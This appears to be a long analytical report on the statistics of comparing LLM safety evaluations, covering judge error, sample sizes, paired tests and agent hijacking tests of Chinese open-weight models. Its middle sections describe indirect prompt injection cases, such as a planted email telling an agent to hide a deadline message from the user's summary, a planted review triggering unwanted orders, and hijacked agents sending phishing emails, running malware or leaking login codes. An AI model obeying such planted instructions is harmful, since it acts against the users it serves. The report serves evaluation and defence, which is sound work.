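The accuracy of automated scoring seems to vary with the model being tested. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes an audit in which people labelled 6,642 answers from four open-weight models, including Qwen3-32B. For plain requests, HarmBench's classifier agreed with people on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Half the answers in each set were harmful, so guessing would give 50% agreement.

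The same classifier was 88.3% accurate on JailbreakQR in Mu's comparison. The audit was much harder, because people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the easy refusals. A judge that scores every answer in an ordinary test would do better than a coin flip. Still, the flagged answers are the ones that produce an ASR, and by the audit's counts only 1,437 of the 6,642, or 22%, were really harmful. (The paper prints the percentages the other way round, but it also says that the least harmful ratings were the most common, which fits the counts.)

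False positives inflate ASR more when the attacker gets many tries. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, a model that gives only harmless answers still has a 63% chance of at least one recorded "success" in 100 tries ($1 - 0.99^{100}$). In the audit, the Best-of-N attack tried up to 10,000 variations of a request. In one comparison, it had the highest reported ASR of the attacks shown, but the lowest after correcting for the share of flagged answers that were actually harmful.

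Using several judges does not solve the problem if they make the same mistakes. In the audit, the judges were sometimes almost unanimous and consistently wrong. Deniz and colleagues scored their tests with two general-purpose judges and found a correlation of 0.985 between the results. This suggests that switching between those judges would change little, but it does not show that either was right.

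A judge's errors may also vary by language. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) introduces CNSafe, a set of 3,100 test cases in Chinese and English. If a judge's false-positive rates were 5% in English and 20% in Chinese, a model with a true ASR of 20% in both languages would look 12 points worse in Chinese. There is little evidence on how large the difference is. Mu's human-labelled collections and Deniz and colleagues' tests are entirely in English. A bilingual comparison should therefore include a human-labelled sample in each language. The labellers also need a shared definition of harm, since CNSafe follows a Chinese standard that may not match those behind American tests.

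Judge error can't explain every gap between models. If R1-0528 and the American models had been equally vulnerable in CAISI's 2025 test, one of the judge's error rates would have had to differ by at least 86 percentage points between them. Judge errors matter most when two models score within 10 or 20 points of each other, as Qwen and DeepSeek models often do.

### How much chance can explain

Even a perfect judge scores only a sample of the possible attacks. When Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania recorded 50 successes in 50 attempts on DeepSeek-R1, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate was about 93% to 100%. If the true rate were 93%, all 50 attacks would still succeed nearly 3% of the time. The sample was large enough to show that R1 was very vulnerable to those attacks, but too small to distinguish a 94% success rate from a 99% one.

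Rates near the middle of the scale are less precise. For $n$ independent prompts, the approximate 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 30 requests and an ASR of 50%, the margin of error is 18 points either way, and the margin on the gap between two such models is about 25 points. A model that complied with none of the 30 could still have a true rate of up to about 12%. CAISI's cyber set is this size, so it can distinguish a model that nearly always refuses from one that nearly always complies, but it can't distinguish between two models that both usually refuse.

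Choosing the best of 30 jailbreaks can also inflate the result. If every jailbreak had a true success rate of 10% on a model and the results varied independently, the highest-scoring one would succeed on about 22% of the 30 requests on average. CAISI guarded against this in its agent hijacking tests by measuring the chosen attack on a separate test set, but it does not mention doing so for the cyber requests.

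Small samples are common in other comparisons too. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) compared DeepSeek versions on 96 jailbreak prompts and on 20 prompts in each of several categories of harm, where one answer changes a category's rate by 5 points. On the jailbreak prompts, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 34.4% with reasoning off and 25.0% with it on, a difference of nine prompts, or 9.4 points. If the two settings had been tested on separate sets of prompts, the margin of error on that difference would be about 13 points, so chance could explain it.

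Reliably detecting small gaps takes far more prompts. A tester would need about 1,470 independent prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 35% and 40%. It also helps to check what a chart's error bars represent. CAISI's bars often show one standard error, which has to be roughly doubled to give a 95% margin.

### Comparing answers to the same prompts

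Most comparisons send the same prompts to every model, which allows a more sensitive test. Suppose a tester sends the same 400 prompts to models A and B.

| | Succeeds on B | Fails on B |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Succeeds on A** | 100 | 60 |
| **Fails on A** | 30 | 210 |

A's ASR is 40% (160 of 400) and B's is 32.5% (130 of 400). An unpaired test treats these as results from two separate sets of prompts. It gives a 95% interval of about 1 to 14 points for the 7.5-point gap. If the models were equally vulnerable, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

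A paired test, known as McNemar's test, ignores the 310 prompts that had the same result on both models. It asks whether the other 90 are split more unevenly than coin flips would be:

$$z = \frac{60-30}{\sqrt{60+30}} \approx 3.16$$

Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 0.2% of the time. The interval for the gap also narrows, to about 3 to 12 points. The paired test is more sensitive here because some prompts are stronger than others, and pairing keeps that variation from adding to the uncertainty about the gap.

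The choice of test can change the conclusion. With half as many prompts and the same proportions, the chance would be about 12% in the unpaired test and 3% in the paired one, so the difference would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only in the paired test. Readers can't run the paired test from the two attack success rates alone, so publishers should release the result for each prompt, or at least the four numbers in the table.

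### When 400 prompts are worth 60

Both tests assume that the prompts are independent. Attack libraries often break this assumption, because a tester can insert 20 different harmful requests into one jailbreak template. If a model has learned to recognise the template, it may refuse all 20.

Suppose the library has 20 templates with 20 prompts each, and the results within a template have a correlation of 0.3. On this scale, 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they are always the same. With $m$ prompts per template and a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of prompts is

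$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho} = \frac{400}{1 + 19 \times 0.3} \approx 60$$

At an ASR of 50%, the margin of error grows from about 5 points to nearly 13. Adding more prompts to the same templates barely helps, since 800 prompts from 20 templates would give only as much precision as about 63 independent prompts. Spreading the original 400 over 40 templates would give as much as about 108.

Correlation between prompts could change the conclusion of Protect AI's comparison. Its result can be read as DeepSeek-V3-0324 having an ASR either about 9 points or 25 points higher than Qwen2.5-Max's. With 400 independent prompts, the margin of error on the gap would be about 7 points in an unpaired test, so chance would be an unlikely explanation for even the 9-point gap. If the prompts came from 20 templates, with a correlation of 0.3 between prompts from the same template, the margin would be about 17 points.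 A 9-point gap could then easily be luck, but with a 25-point gap DeepSeek would still be clearly worse.

DeepSeek's own jailbreak test used many more templates. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the company wrote 2,232 of them and combined them at random with questions from its safety test. This greatly reduces clustering by template, though several prompts may still share a question.

A tester can allow for clustering in a paired comparison by resampling whole templates. The tester draws 20 templates at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gap between the models. After several thousand such draws, the middle 95% of these gaps gives an approximate 95% confidence interval.

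#### Repeated runs

Running the same prompt several times creates clusters too. If a tester runs 100 prompts five times each, and the correlation between runs of the same prompt is 0.67, then by the same formula the 500 answers give about as much information as 136 independent prompts. CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek's code is a more extreme case, because its 30,250 answers per model came from only 50 programming tasks.

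Repeated runs are still useful for finding prompts that a model refuses only some of the time. A single run at temperature 0 avoids this kind of clustering, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty from testing only some of the possible prompts.

### Ranking many models

The more models a table contains, the more gaps will appear by chance. Suppose ten models all have a true ASR of 20%, and a tester tries 100 different prompts on each. On average, the highest and lowest measured ASRs will be about 12 points apart.

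Twenty models make 190 possible pairs. If a reader tested every pair at the usual 5% level and the models were all equally resistant, about nine or ten pairs would seem to differ. A simple remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of pairs, which lowers the threshold to about 0.026%. The gap in the example of 400 shared prompts has a probability of about 0.2%, so it would no longer count as significant.

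This correction is for readers who search the whole table for differences. A buyer who had already narrowed the choice to one Qwen model and one DeepSeek model can test that pair alone at the 5% level. For everyone else, a range of plausible ranks, such as "third to ninth", would reflect the uncertainty better than a single position.

### Combining scores

Many publishers combine several tests into one score, which makes the choice of weights another source of error. Deniz and colleagues created six weight profiles for different users, such as healthcare providers and developers of coding assistants. Among the top 15 models, switching profiles reversed the order of 27% of pairs on average, and GPT-4o moved by as many as 13 places. Under 10,000 random sets of weights, models mostly stayed in the same broad tier, but their order within it often changed.

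Their scores for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-27B show how little it can take. The overall score is the plain average of nine scores, so resistance to jailbreaks counts for one ninth, or 11.1%. R1's overall lead is only 0.6 points. It scores 51.8 on jailbreaks and averages 80.1 on the other eight, while Qwen scores 99.5 on jailbreaks and averages 73.5 on the rest. If $w$ is the weight given to jailbreaks, the models are level when

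$$51.8w + 80.1(1-w) = 99.5w + 73.5(1-w)$$

which gives $w \approx 12\%$. Raising the weight of jailbreaks by about one percentage point is enough to put Qwen ahead. For the bookshop, which cares far more about jailbreaks than about secure code, Qwen would be the obvious choice of the two.

Readers can do this calculation because Deniz and colleagues publish all nine scores. They can't do it for PointGuard AI's overall risk scores, which came without a breakdown.

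## Testing models as agents that read untrusted data

A customer who jailbreaks the bookshop's assistant gets what they asked for, whereas a planted review that hijacks the assistant harms the customer, for example by making it order twelve copies of a novel they didn't want. A company that trusts its staff may therefore care little about a model's jailbreak score but a great deal about hijacking, especially once the model can send email, spend money or run programs.

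These agents are vulnerable because the developer's instructions and the material to be read usually reach the model as one combined input, as CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains. An attacker can exploit this by putting instructions in a document the agent will read.

### A hijacked email summary

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated case in which a user asks an agent to check for urgent email. The agent calls a tool that fetches the inbox. One message concerns a critical deadline. Another looks like marketing but contains instructions for the agent to mark the deadline message as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the agent follows these instructions, and the user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

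Training a model to refuse harmful requests may not help much here, because marking an email as read is a normal task for an email assistant and is harmful only because the user didn't want it. A program can also judge the result by checking the agent's log for the attacker's action, which is more reliable than asking a language model whether an answer is harmful.

The tester should run each case with and without the hidden instruction and report two rates:

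- **Task completion without attack** is the share of users' tasks that the agent finishes when nobody interferes.
- **Hijacking under attack** is the share of attacked cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's task. This is the attack success rate (ASR) of a hijacking test.

Some testers also report how often the agent finishes the user's task while under attack. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) gives all three rates for attacks that tamper with the user's task.

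| Model | Hijacked | User's task done, no attack | User's task done, under attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 23.2% | 94.4% | 79.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 17.4% | 87.8% | 81.6% |
| GLM-5 | 12.9% | 97.8% | 86.1% |

GLM-5 has the lowest hijacking rate and completes the most tasks, so its low rate can't be due to poor task performance. Kimi's advantage over DeepSeek is less clear, because Kimi completes fewer tasks even when it isn't attacked. Dividing each model's hijacking rate by its completion rate without an attack corrects crudely for this, and Kimi's rate is still lower, at about 20% compared with 25% for DeepSeek.

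The wording around the untrusted text also affects these gaps. With a "sandwich" defence, which normally means repeating the user's request after the untrusted text, the hijacking rates fell to 16.6% for DeepSeek, 10.3% for Kimi and 9.8% for GLM-5. Kimi's rate had been 4.5 points higher than GLM-5's, and the defence narrowed that gap to half a point.

### When a weak agent looks secure

As in jailbreak tests, an agent can seem resistant to attack because it lacks skill. If the bookshop's assistant obeys the planted review but can't work the order form, it fails to order the twelve copies and the tester records no hijacking. Suppose agent A follows hidden instructions in 20% of cases and finishes the attacker's task in 90% of those, for an ASR of 18%. Agent B follows them in 50% of cases but finishes the task in only 30% of those, for an ASR of 15%. B looks slightly safer, although it follows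 hidden instructions more than twice as often.

If B finishes only a third of its users' tasks when it is not under attack, its low ASR is weak evidence that it resists attacks. Testers can also count partial completion of the attacker's task, so that an agent that starts the task and gets stuck no longer passes.

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) measured how often attacks hidden in documents succeeded, but not whether the models' ordinary output was correct. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average attack success rate of 89.7% shows that it was vulnerable, even without a completion rate. For two small models that both scored 10%, the completion rate would be essential to interpreting the scores.

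### Tailored attacks and repeated attempts

CAISI published its first agent hijacking experiments in January 2025. The experiments used AgentDojo, an open-source test from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, Slack messaging and banking. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the most resistant models on that test.

The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent in 11% of cases. Testers from CAISI and UK AISI then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed these attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others, where the strongest succeeded in 81% of cases. A company that had seen only the 11% figure would have badly underestimated its risk. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the system.

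CAISI also tried five attacker tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average attack success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25 attempts at each attack. If every attack had an independent 57% chance of success on each attempt, practically all of them would succeed at least once in 25 attempts. The average was only 80%, so some attacks must have had a far lower chance than others.

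The results for individual tasks fit this. The attacks often got the agent to download and run a malicious script but rarely got it to steal files, which took several steps. Two models could therefore both score 57% even if one sends harmless emails to strangers and the other runs strangers' software. A comparison should give the rate for each attacker task as well as the average.

### HijackEval

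CAISI now has its own private test, HijackEval, and used it in its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2. The model works as an agent in a simulated office, with tools for handling invented emails, calendar events and documents. CAISI hides an attack in this material and checks whether the agent partly or fully completes the attacker's task.

One part of HijackEval uses 31 attacks from public sources. It covers four attacker tasks and three routes by which an attack can arrive (email, calendar event or document), which makes 12 combinations. For each combination and each model, CAISI tries the attacks on a development set of scenarios, picks the most successful one and scores it on a separate test set.

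In the other, adaptive part, an automated system searches for attacks tailored to each model, testing one candidate at a time. CAISI plots the ASR of the best attack found so far at each point in the search. A model is more resistant if its curve stays low for longer. This part covers only one attacker task and one route. CAISI ran the search five times per model and reports the median and interquartile range.

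#### The results for GLM-5.2

No public attack hijacked GLM-5.2 in the test. In the adaptive part, it appeared to withstand more candidate attacks than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. Part of the American models' lead may come from filters, which the open-weight models again lacked. CAISI names DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 as the other open-weight models in its security and safeguards tests, and shows the models' hijacking rates in charts but doesn't discuss them individually.

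CAISI did not include a Qwen model, so a buyer can't use HijackEval to compare Qwen's resistance to hijacking with that of DeepSeek or GLM-5.2.

#### Why only "probably"

In its chapter on agent security, CAISI writes that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust against hijacking than other open-weight models. In its executive summary, it uses the weaker "potentially" and limits the claim to the Chinese open-weight models it evaluated. CAISI does not explain the wording, but the design of the test gives good reasons for caution.

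A model that scores zero may still fail sometimes. CAISI doesn't give the number of test scenarios, but if there were 120 independent ones, a model with no failures could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3%. CAISI also used a development set to choose the best of 31 attacks. If all of them failed there, it had no basis for choosing between them and might have passed over one that works occasionally.

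The adaptive part is a harder test, but it covers only one attacker task and one route. Five searches per model are enough to reveal a large difference. If two models were equally resistant, the chance that all five searches on a given model would take longer than all five on the other is only 1 in 252. The searches show how much luck affects the search, but not whether the ranking would hold for other tasks. CAISI found large differences between tasks in its earlier experiments.

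The search also depends on which model acts as the attacker. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) compared several models in that role and found that the stronger ones were better at rewording an attack to avoid suspicion. A stronger attacker might narrow or widen GLM-5.2's lead.

CAISI does not report how often each agent completed its ordinary office work. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, so a lack of ability is unlikely to explain its low attack success rate. The missing figure matters more for the models with higher rates, because any difficulty using the office tools would have made them look more secure than they are.

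The result also applies only to GLM-5.2, since CAISI's later assessments of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 concerned cyber capabilities.

#### DeepSeek's result in 2025

CAISI's best-known hijacking figure dates from September 2025, when NIST announced that agents built on DeepSeek-R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details.

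A ratio such as "12 times" doesn't show how large the risk is, because it could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%. The rates for individual tasks are more informative. DeepSeek V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of cases and GPT-5 in none, according to Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns*. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports that DeepSeek R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models.

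Gaps of 33 and 48 points are unlikely to be due to chance, but like CAISI's jailbreak figure for R1-0528, they are now mainly of historical interest.

### The Gray Swan competition

Automated searches can miss attacks that people would think of. In late 2025 the security company Gray Swan AI invited the public to hijack 13 models for $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against every model.

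The competition had 41 scenarios. The published success rates exclude four of these, which came from a pilot round. The agents used ordinary tools such as email in some scenarios, edited code in others, and operated a computer through its screen in the rest. The participants could see the conversation so far and knew which action they had to trigger. Real attackers rarely know as much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks with a single injection.

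In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the attacker's action and its final reply didn't reveal the attack. An agent that deleted a user's files and then admitted it would count as having resisted. The attack success rate (ASR) can therefore greatly understate how often agents take harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the attacker's action in about 16% of attempts, but its ASR was 8.5% because only about half of those attempts also met the conditions on the reply. The 16% figure is more relevant to a buyer who worries mainly about the actions themselves.

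Anthropic proposed the competition, helped to sponsor it and made the model with the lowest ASR, Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%. Participants did not know which model they were attacking, which gives some protection against bias. Gray Swan also asked providers to turn off their filters, so in this respect the competition compares open and closed models more evenly than HijackEval does.

#### Qwen's rank depends on the attacks

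After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 of the successful attacks and ran them against all the models. The three Chinese models ranked in a different order.

| Model | ASR in the competition | ASR on the collected attacks |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.4% (808 of 15,026) | 51% or less |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.8% (589 of 12,299) | 30% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 4.2% (781 of 18,733) | 53% |

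The rates on the right are much higher because every collected attack had already worked on at least one model. DeepSeek's rate is an upper limit, inferred from the paper's statement that Qwen and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%) were the two most vulnerable models.

Qwen did best of the three in the competition and worst on the collected attacks. This may be partly because only Qwen could read images, so only it faced the scenarios with a computer screen. Participants also chose what to attack and how often, and the 50 most active made about 88% of the attempts. A model's rate in the competition therefore depends partly on who attacked it and how skilled they were.

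The collection isn't neutral either, because 276 of its attacks came from successes against Qwen and only 211 from successes against Kimi, but this doesn't explain Qwen's higher rate. Even if all 276 worked on Qwen again, along with all 230 attacks that only models with vision could face, removing both groups would leave Qwen's ASR at 42% or more. Kimi's ASR on the same remaining attacks could be no higher than about 34%. Kimi had the benefit of reasoning, which was off for Qwen, but a version of Kimi K2 without reasoning had an ASR of 35% on the collection.

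Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The figures above are for older models.

#### Attacks transfer mostly one way

The attacks that beat the strongest models also often worked on the others. The collection included 44 attacks that participants had used successfully against Claude Opus 4.5, and these succeeded 44 to 81% of the time on every other model. The attacks that had beaten Qwen succeeded 0% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25 to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes the same pattern.

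Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack can get past strong safety training only by exploiting a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, and that other models share this weakness. Simpler tricks are enough for a vulnerable model, but stronger models have learned to ignore them. The pattern may be somewhat exaggerated, because participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model for another.

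### Building a fair attack set

Attacks transfer unevenly between models, so the ranking depends partly on which models the tester used to develop the attack library. If those models were weak, few of the attacks will succeed against strong models, which will all get similar scores. Attacks that have beaten a strong model are more useful because they also reveal differences among weaker models.

Two equally robust models can get different scores if most of the attacks were developed on one of them. Suppose that attacks developed on model A succeed 60% of the time on A and 30% on B, while attacks developed on B succeed 30% of the time on A and 60% on B. If 80 of a library's 100 attacks come from A and 20 from B, the attack success rate is 54% for A and 36% for B. If 80 come from B and 20 from A, the figures swap. The rates are equal, at 45%, only when half the attacks come from each model.

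Gray Swan publicly released 95 attacks that had succeeded against Qwen and had not worked on any closed model. It had good reason to withhold the rest, since publishing attacks that still work on popular products would help criminals. But anyone who uses these 95 to compare Qwen with DeepSeek is using a test that Qwen is known to fail. The attacks will also almost never succeed against a closed model from the competition, because Gray Swan released only those that had failed on such models.

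For a comparison of Qwen and DeepSeek, the fairest fixed set of attacks would come from attacks on other, stronger models. These favour neither model and are likely to work often enough on both to show a difference. They are scarce, though, and with 44 independent attacks and an ASR of 60%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. Near-copies, which are common in this kind of data, would make it wider. The largest group of similar attacks in the Gray Swan collection contained 63 variations on one template.

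A tester who needs more attacks can use equal numbers developed against Qwen and against DeepSeek, and report the results separately for each set. If Qwen does better on both sets, its lead doesn't depend on the mix. If each model does worse on the attacks developed against it, the results mainly reflect where the attacks came from, and the tester should run the same adaptive search against both models before ranking them.

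## Checking a ranking against other evaluators

A buyer who sees Kimi K2.6 ranked above DeepSeek V4 Pro can check whether another evaluator ranked them the same way. The best check is a second test of the same two checkpoints with different attacks and a different judge. Such tests are rare because evaluators tend to pick new models. More often, the second test covers an earlier or later release. If the results conflict, the buyer has to work out whether the first ranking was wrong or the models changed.

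### The same developers in different tests

Three evaluators give enough detail to compare models from at least two Chinese developers. Adversa AI's *AI Red Teaming Reasoning LLM US vs China* (2025) tried four jailbreaks on seven models, with one request for each jailbreak. Holistic AI's *What We Learned from Red Teaming the Latest Open Source Generative AI* reports sending each model about 300 prompts, some of them harmless. Its introduction discusses DeepSeek-R1, and TechRepublic listed R1 among the models tested, but the DeepSeek results are for V3.2-Exp, a later experimental release. Ubicloud's study included prompt injection as well as jailbreaks.

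The percentages below are the share of attacks that each model resisted, so higher is better.

| Evaluator | Attacks | Sample per model | Judge | Checkpoints, most resistant first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversa AI, February 2025 | Four types of jailbreak | 4 | Not stated | Qwen2.5-Max (25%); DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi 1.5 (0%) |
| Holistic AI, November 2025 | Jailbreaks, including role-play | About 300, not all of them jailbreaks | Not stated | MiniMax M2 (100%); DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (87%); Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct (84%); Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 (42%); QwQ-32B (32%) |
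| Ubicloud, July 2026 | Public jailbreaks | 200 | JailbreakBench's classifier, final answer only | Kimi K2.6 (100%); DeepSeek V4 Pro (93.5%) |
| Ubicloud, July 2026 | Adaptive jailbreaks | 12 | Repeat run and review, reasoning included | Kimi K2.6 (58.3%); DeepSeek V4 Pro (25.0%) |
| Ubicloud, July 2026 | Public prompt injections | 520 | Each benchmark's own scoring | Kimi K2.6 (99.8%); DeepSeek V4 Pro (59.0%) |
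| Ubicloud, July 2026 | Adaptive prompt injections | 12 or 15 | Repeat run and review, reasoning included | DeepSeek V4 Pro (58.3%); Kimi K2.6 (40.0%) |

DeepSeek ranks above Kimi in two rows, below it in three and level with it in one.

Adversa AI's row deserves the least weight. A single answer separates Qwen from the other two, and the company's text contradicts its table on one of the four jailbreaks. According to the text, that jailbreak worked on only DeepSeek and Qwen, but the table lists four models, including Kimi. If the text is right, Kimi also resisted one attack and ties with Qwen.

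The 3-point gap Holistic AI reported between DeepSeek and Qwen3-VL is also too small to mean much. Even if all 300 prompts were jailbreaks, the margin of error on that gap would be nearly 6 points. DeepSeek's 45-point lead over Kimi is too large to be due to chance.

### Why Kimi overtook DeepSeek

DeepSeek's 45-point lead over Kimi became a 6.5-point deficit in Ubicloud's study, which used public jailbreaks. DeepSeek's results in the two studies are close, at 87% and 93.5%. Kimi's rose from 42% to 100%, so the reversal comes from Kimi's increase.

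Moonshot had moved from K2 to K2.6 between the two studies, but the attacks had also changed, so these results alone can't separate the effects of the two changes. Tong and colleagues tested two Kimi releases with the same attacks and the same judge, and found that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Kimi-K2 but lost to Kimi-K2.5. Version differences are therefore enough to explain the conflict, though Ubicloud's public jailbreaks may also have been easier to resist than Holistic AI's.

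Evaluations of MiniMax M2 also conflict, apparently because they used different attacks. Holistic AI recorded no successful jailbreak against the model, but the multi-turn attacks in *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* succeeded on most requests about privacy.

It is harder to tell how much the judges contributed, since neither Adversa AI nor Holistic AI describes one. Beijing-AISI's *Jailbreak Attack Results Leaderboard* lets readers examine this by scoring attacks with fixed rules and, separately, with GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B as judges. If a Qwen model outranked a DeepSeek model only when Qwen was the judge, readers would have good reason to distrust the ranking. A ranking that held under all four scoring methods would be more trustworthy, although the judges could still share a mistake.

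### One exact match

Another test of Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 gave a similar score to Holistic AI's low 42%. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, lists a result from Garak, an automated scanner that sent the same checkpoint 256 jailbreak prompts. The model resisted 100 of them, or 39%. The difference between the two scores is well within the margin of error.

The match looks less impressive beside the database's other entries for this checkpoint. Garak also ran two sets of prompt injections, using the same host and detector. The model resisted 88.7% of the first set and 14.8% of the second, according to two separate AVID entries. With results this far apart, a reader could find apparent support for almost any score. Readers can avoid this by deciding which type of attack matches the original test before they look at the numbers.

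### Does DeepSeek come out weaker?

Whether DeepSeek's models are weaker than other Chinese models depends on the rival.

DeepSeek's models were weaker than GLM models in three separate evaluations, which used different attacks and tested different GLM releases. Cisco found GLM-4.5-Air more resistant than DeepSeek-V3.1 to both single-prompt and multi-turn attacks. *Beyond Instruction Override* reports a lower hijacking rate for GLM-5 than for DeepSeek-V3.1. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 potentially more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models it tested, which included DeepSeek V4.

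How DeepSeek compares with Kimi depends on the release. DeepSeek did better than Kimi K2, but Tong and colleagues found Kimi K2.5 more resistant to jailbreaks than DeepSeek V3.2, and Ubicloud found Kimi K2.6 more resistant than DeepSeek V4 Pro. The models in each pair were released at around the same time. Tong and colleagues work mostly at research institutes in Beijing, and a cloud company commissioned the second study, so a shared interest is unlikely to explain why the two studies agree.

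Evaluators do not consistently rank DeepSeek above or below Qwen. Qwen did better in Protect AI's tests and in most of Tong and colleagues' pairings. In Cisco's tests, Qwen did better on single prompts but worse in conversations. Holistic AI put DeepSeek roughly level with one Qwen model and 55 points ahead of another, QwQ-32B. Krishna and colleagues also found a DeepSeek model ahead of QwQ-32B, but by only 4 points.

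#### How large is the gap with Kimi?

Ubicloud's overall scores, 93.8 for Kimi K2.6 and 78.9 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, probably exaggerate the difference. The overall score is the average of five categories, and the prompt-injection category gives equal weight to two benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. DeepSeek failed about ten of the 510 InjecAgent cases, but eight of the only ten scenarios taken from AgentDojo.

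Because the two benchmarks count equally, each AgentDojo scenario is worth one point of the overall score, and eight scenarios account for 8 of the 15 points between the models. If every case counted equally, DeepSeek would have scored about 97% (502 of 520 cases resisted) instead of 59%.

Some of those eight failures may not be hijackings. The study's appendix appears to list task success as the measure for AgentDojo, so an agent that ignored the attacker but didn't finish its user's task could also have counted as a failure.

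In the adaptive test, the order on prompt injection reversed. Attacks succeeded in 5 of 12 cases on DeepSeek and 9 of 15 on Kimi, a difference that chance could easily produce. The public jailbreaks are better evidence for Kimi's lead, since 13 of the 200 worked on DeepSeek and none on Kimi.

### A perfect score and a successful jailbreak

In July 2026, the same month Ubicloud published Kimi K2.6's perfect score, the security-testing company Mindgard found a way to jailbreak the model. According to Mint, which cites a BBC report, Mindgard got K2.6 and another model, K3 Swarm, to discuss biological weapons and assassinations. Moonshot told the BBC it was reviewing the findings and discussing them with Mindgard.

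Both results can be true. Ubicloud's testers sent 200 prewritten prompts, and all of them failed. Mindgard's researchers could try any approach and needed only one that worked. The 200 failures suggest that similar prompts would succeed less than about 2% of the time, but that limit doesn't apply to new techniques.

Ubicloud's study had already found such techniques. In its adaptive test, 5 of 12 attack ideas succeeded against K2.6. That result is much closer to Mindgard's finding than the perfect score is. Part of the difference may come from the adaptive test's stricter scoring, which also covered the model's reasoning.

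The two teams may also have used different configurations. Mindgard said that a jailbroken K2.6 could let hackers run code on computing resources connected to the model, which suggests that the company tested a version with tools. Mindgard also did not establish whether the information about weapons would work, so its finding shows that the safeguards failed but not how much the answers would help an attacker.

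These findings don't show that Kimi is less secure than DeepSeek. FAR.AI found three jailbreaks that nearly always worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so attackers can get past the safeguards on both models. Comparing them would require trying Mindgard's technique on DeepSeek too, or measuring how long the same testers take to break each model.

### What the publishers stand to gain

Holistic AI sells software for testing and protecting AI systems, and its article ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration. The article concludes that Chinese open models are good enough to adopt but that businesses need an added layer of protection, which suits the company's product well. Ubicloud's study also recommends added safeguards and presents building them as a possible next step. Ubicloud used Claude Opus 4.8 to help run and write the study, and the same model ranked first in it.

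Interests like these probably affect the level of the scores more than the order of the Chinese models. A company that sells protection benefits when models look easy to break, but it gains little from putting Kimi above DeepSeek. DeepSeek is a partial exception, because a bad result for a famous name attracts more attention.

Press coverage can make one source with a stake in the results look like two sources. The TechRepublic article on Holistic AI's tests repeats the company's scores and recommends its platform, so treating the article as confirmation counts the same test twice.

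Governments have interests too. CAISI's listed duties include representing US interests abroad and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. NIST's September 2025 announcement of CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

Chinese institutes have similar reasons to favour their own country's companies. CAICT, the state research body, anonymised most of its results, which spares the companies embarrassment, whatever the reason. But evaluators sometimes publish results that don't favour their own country's companies. Tong and colleagues named DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale as failing 45% of jailbreak attempts, and CAISI reported in 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

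A publisher's motive is a reason to check a result more closely, but showing that the result is wrong takes evidence such as a flaw in the method. Ubicloud's ten heavily weighted scenarios would distort the score just as much if a charity had published the study, and Adversa AI's text would contradict its table whoever had published it.

A useful check is whether a flaw works in the publisher's favour. CAISI left filters on only for the American models, which makes them look better. But this doesn't affect the ranking of GLM against DeepSeek, where CAISI has no obvious favourite.

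### The case against CAISI's DeepSeek evaluations

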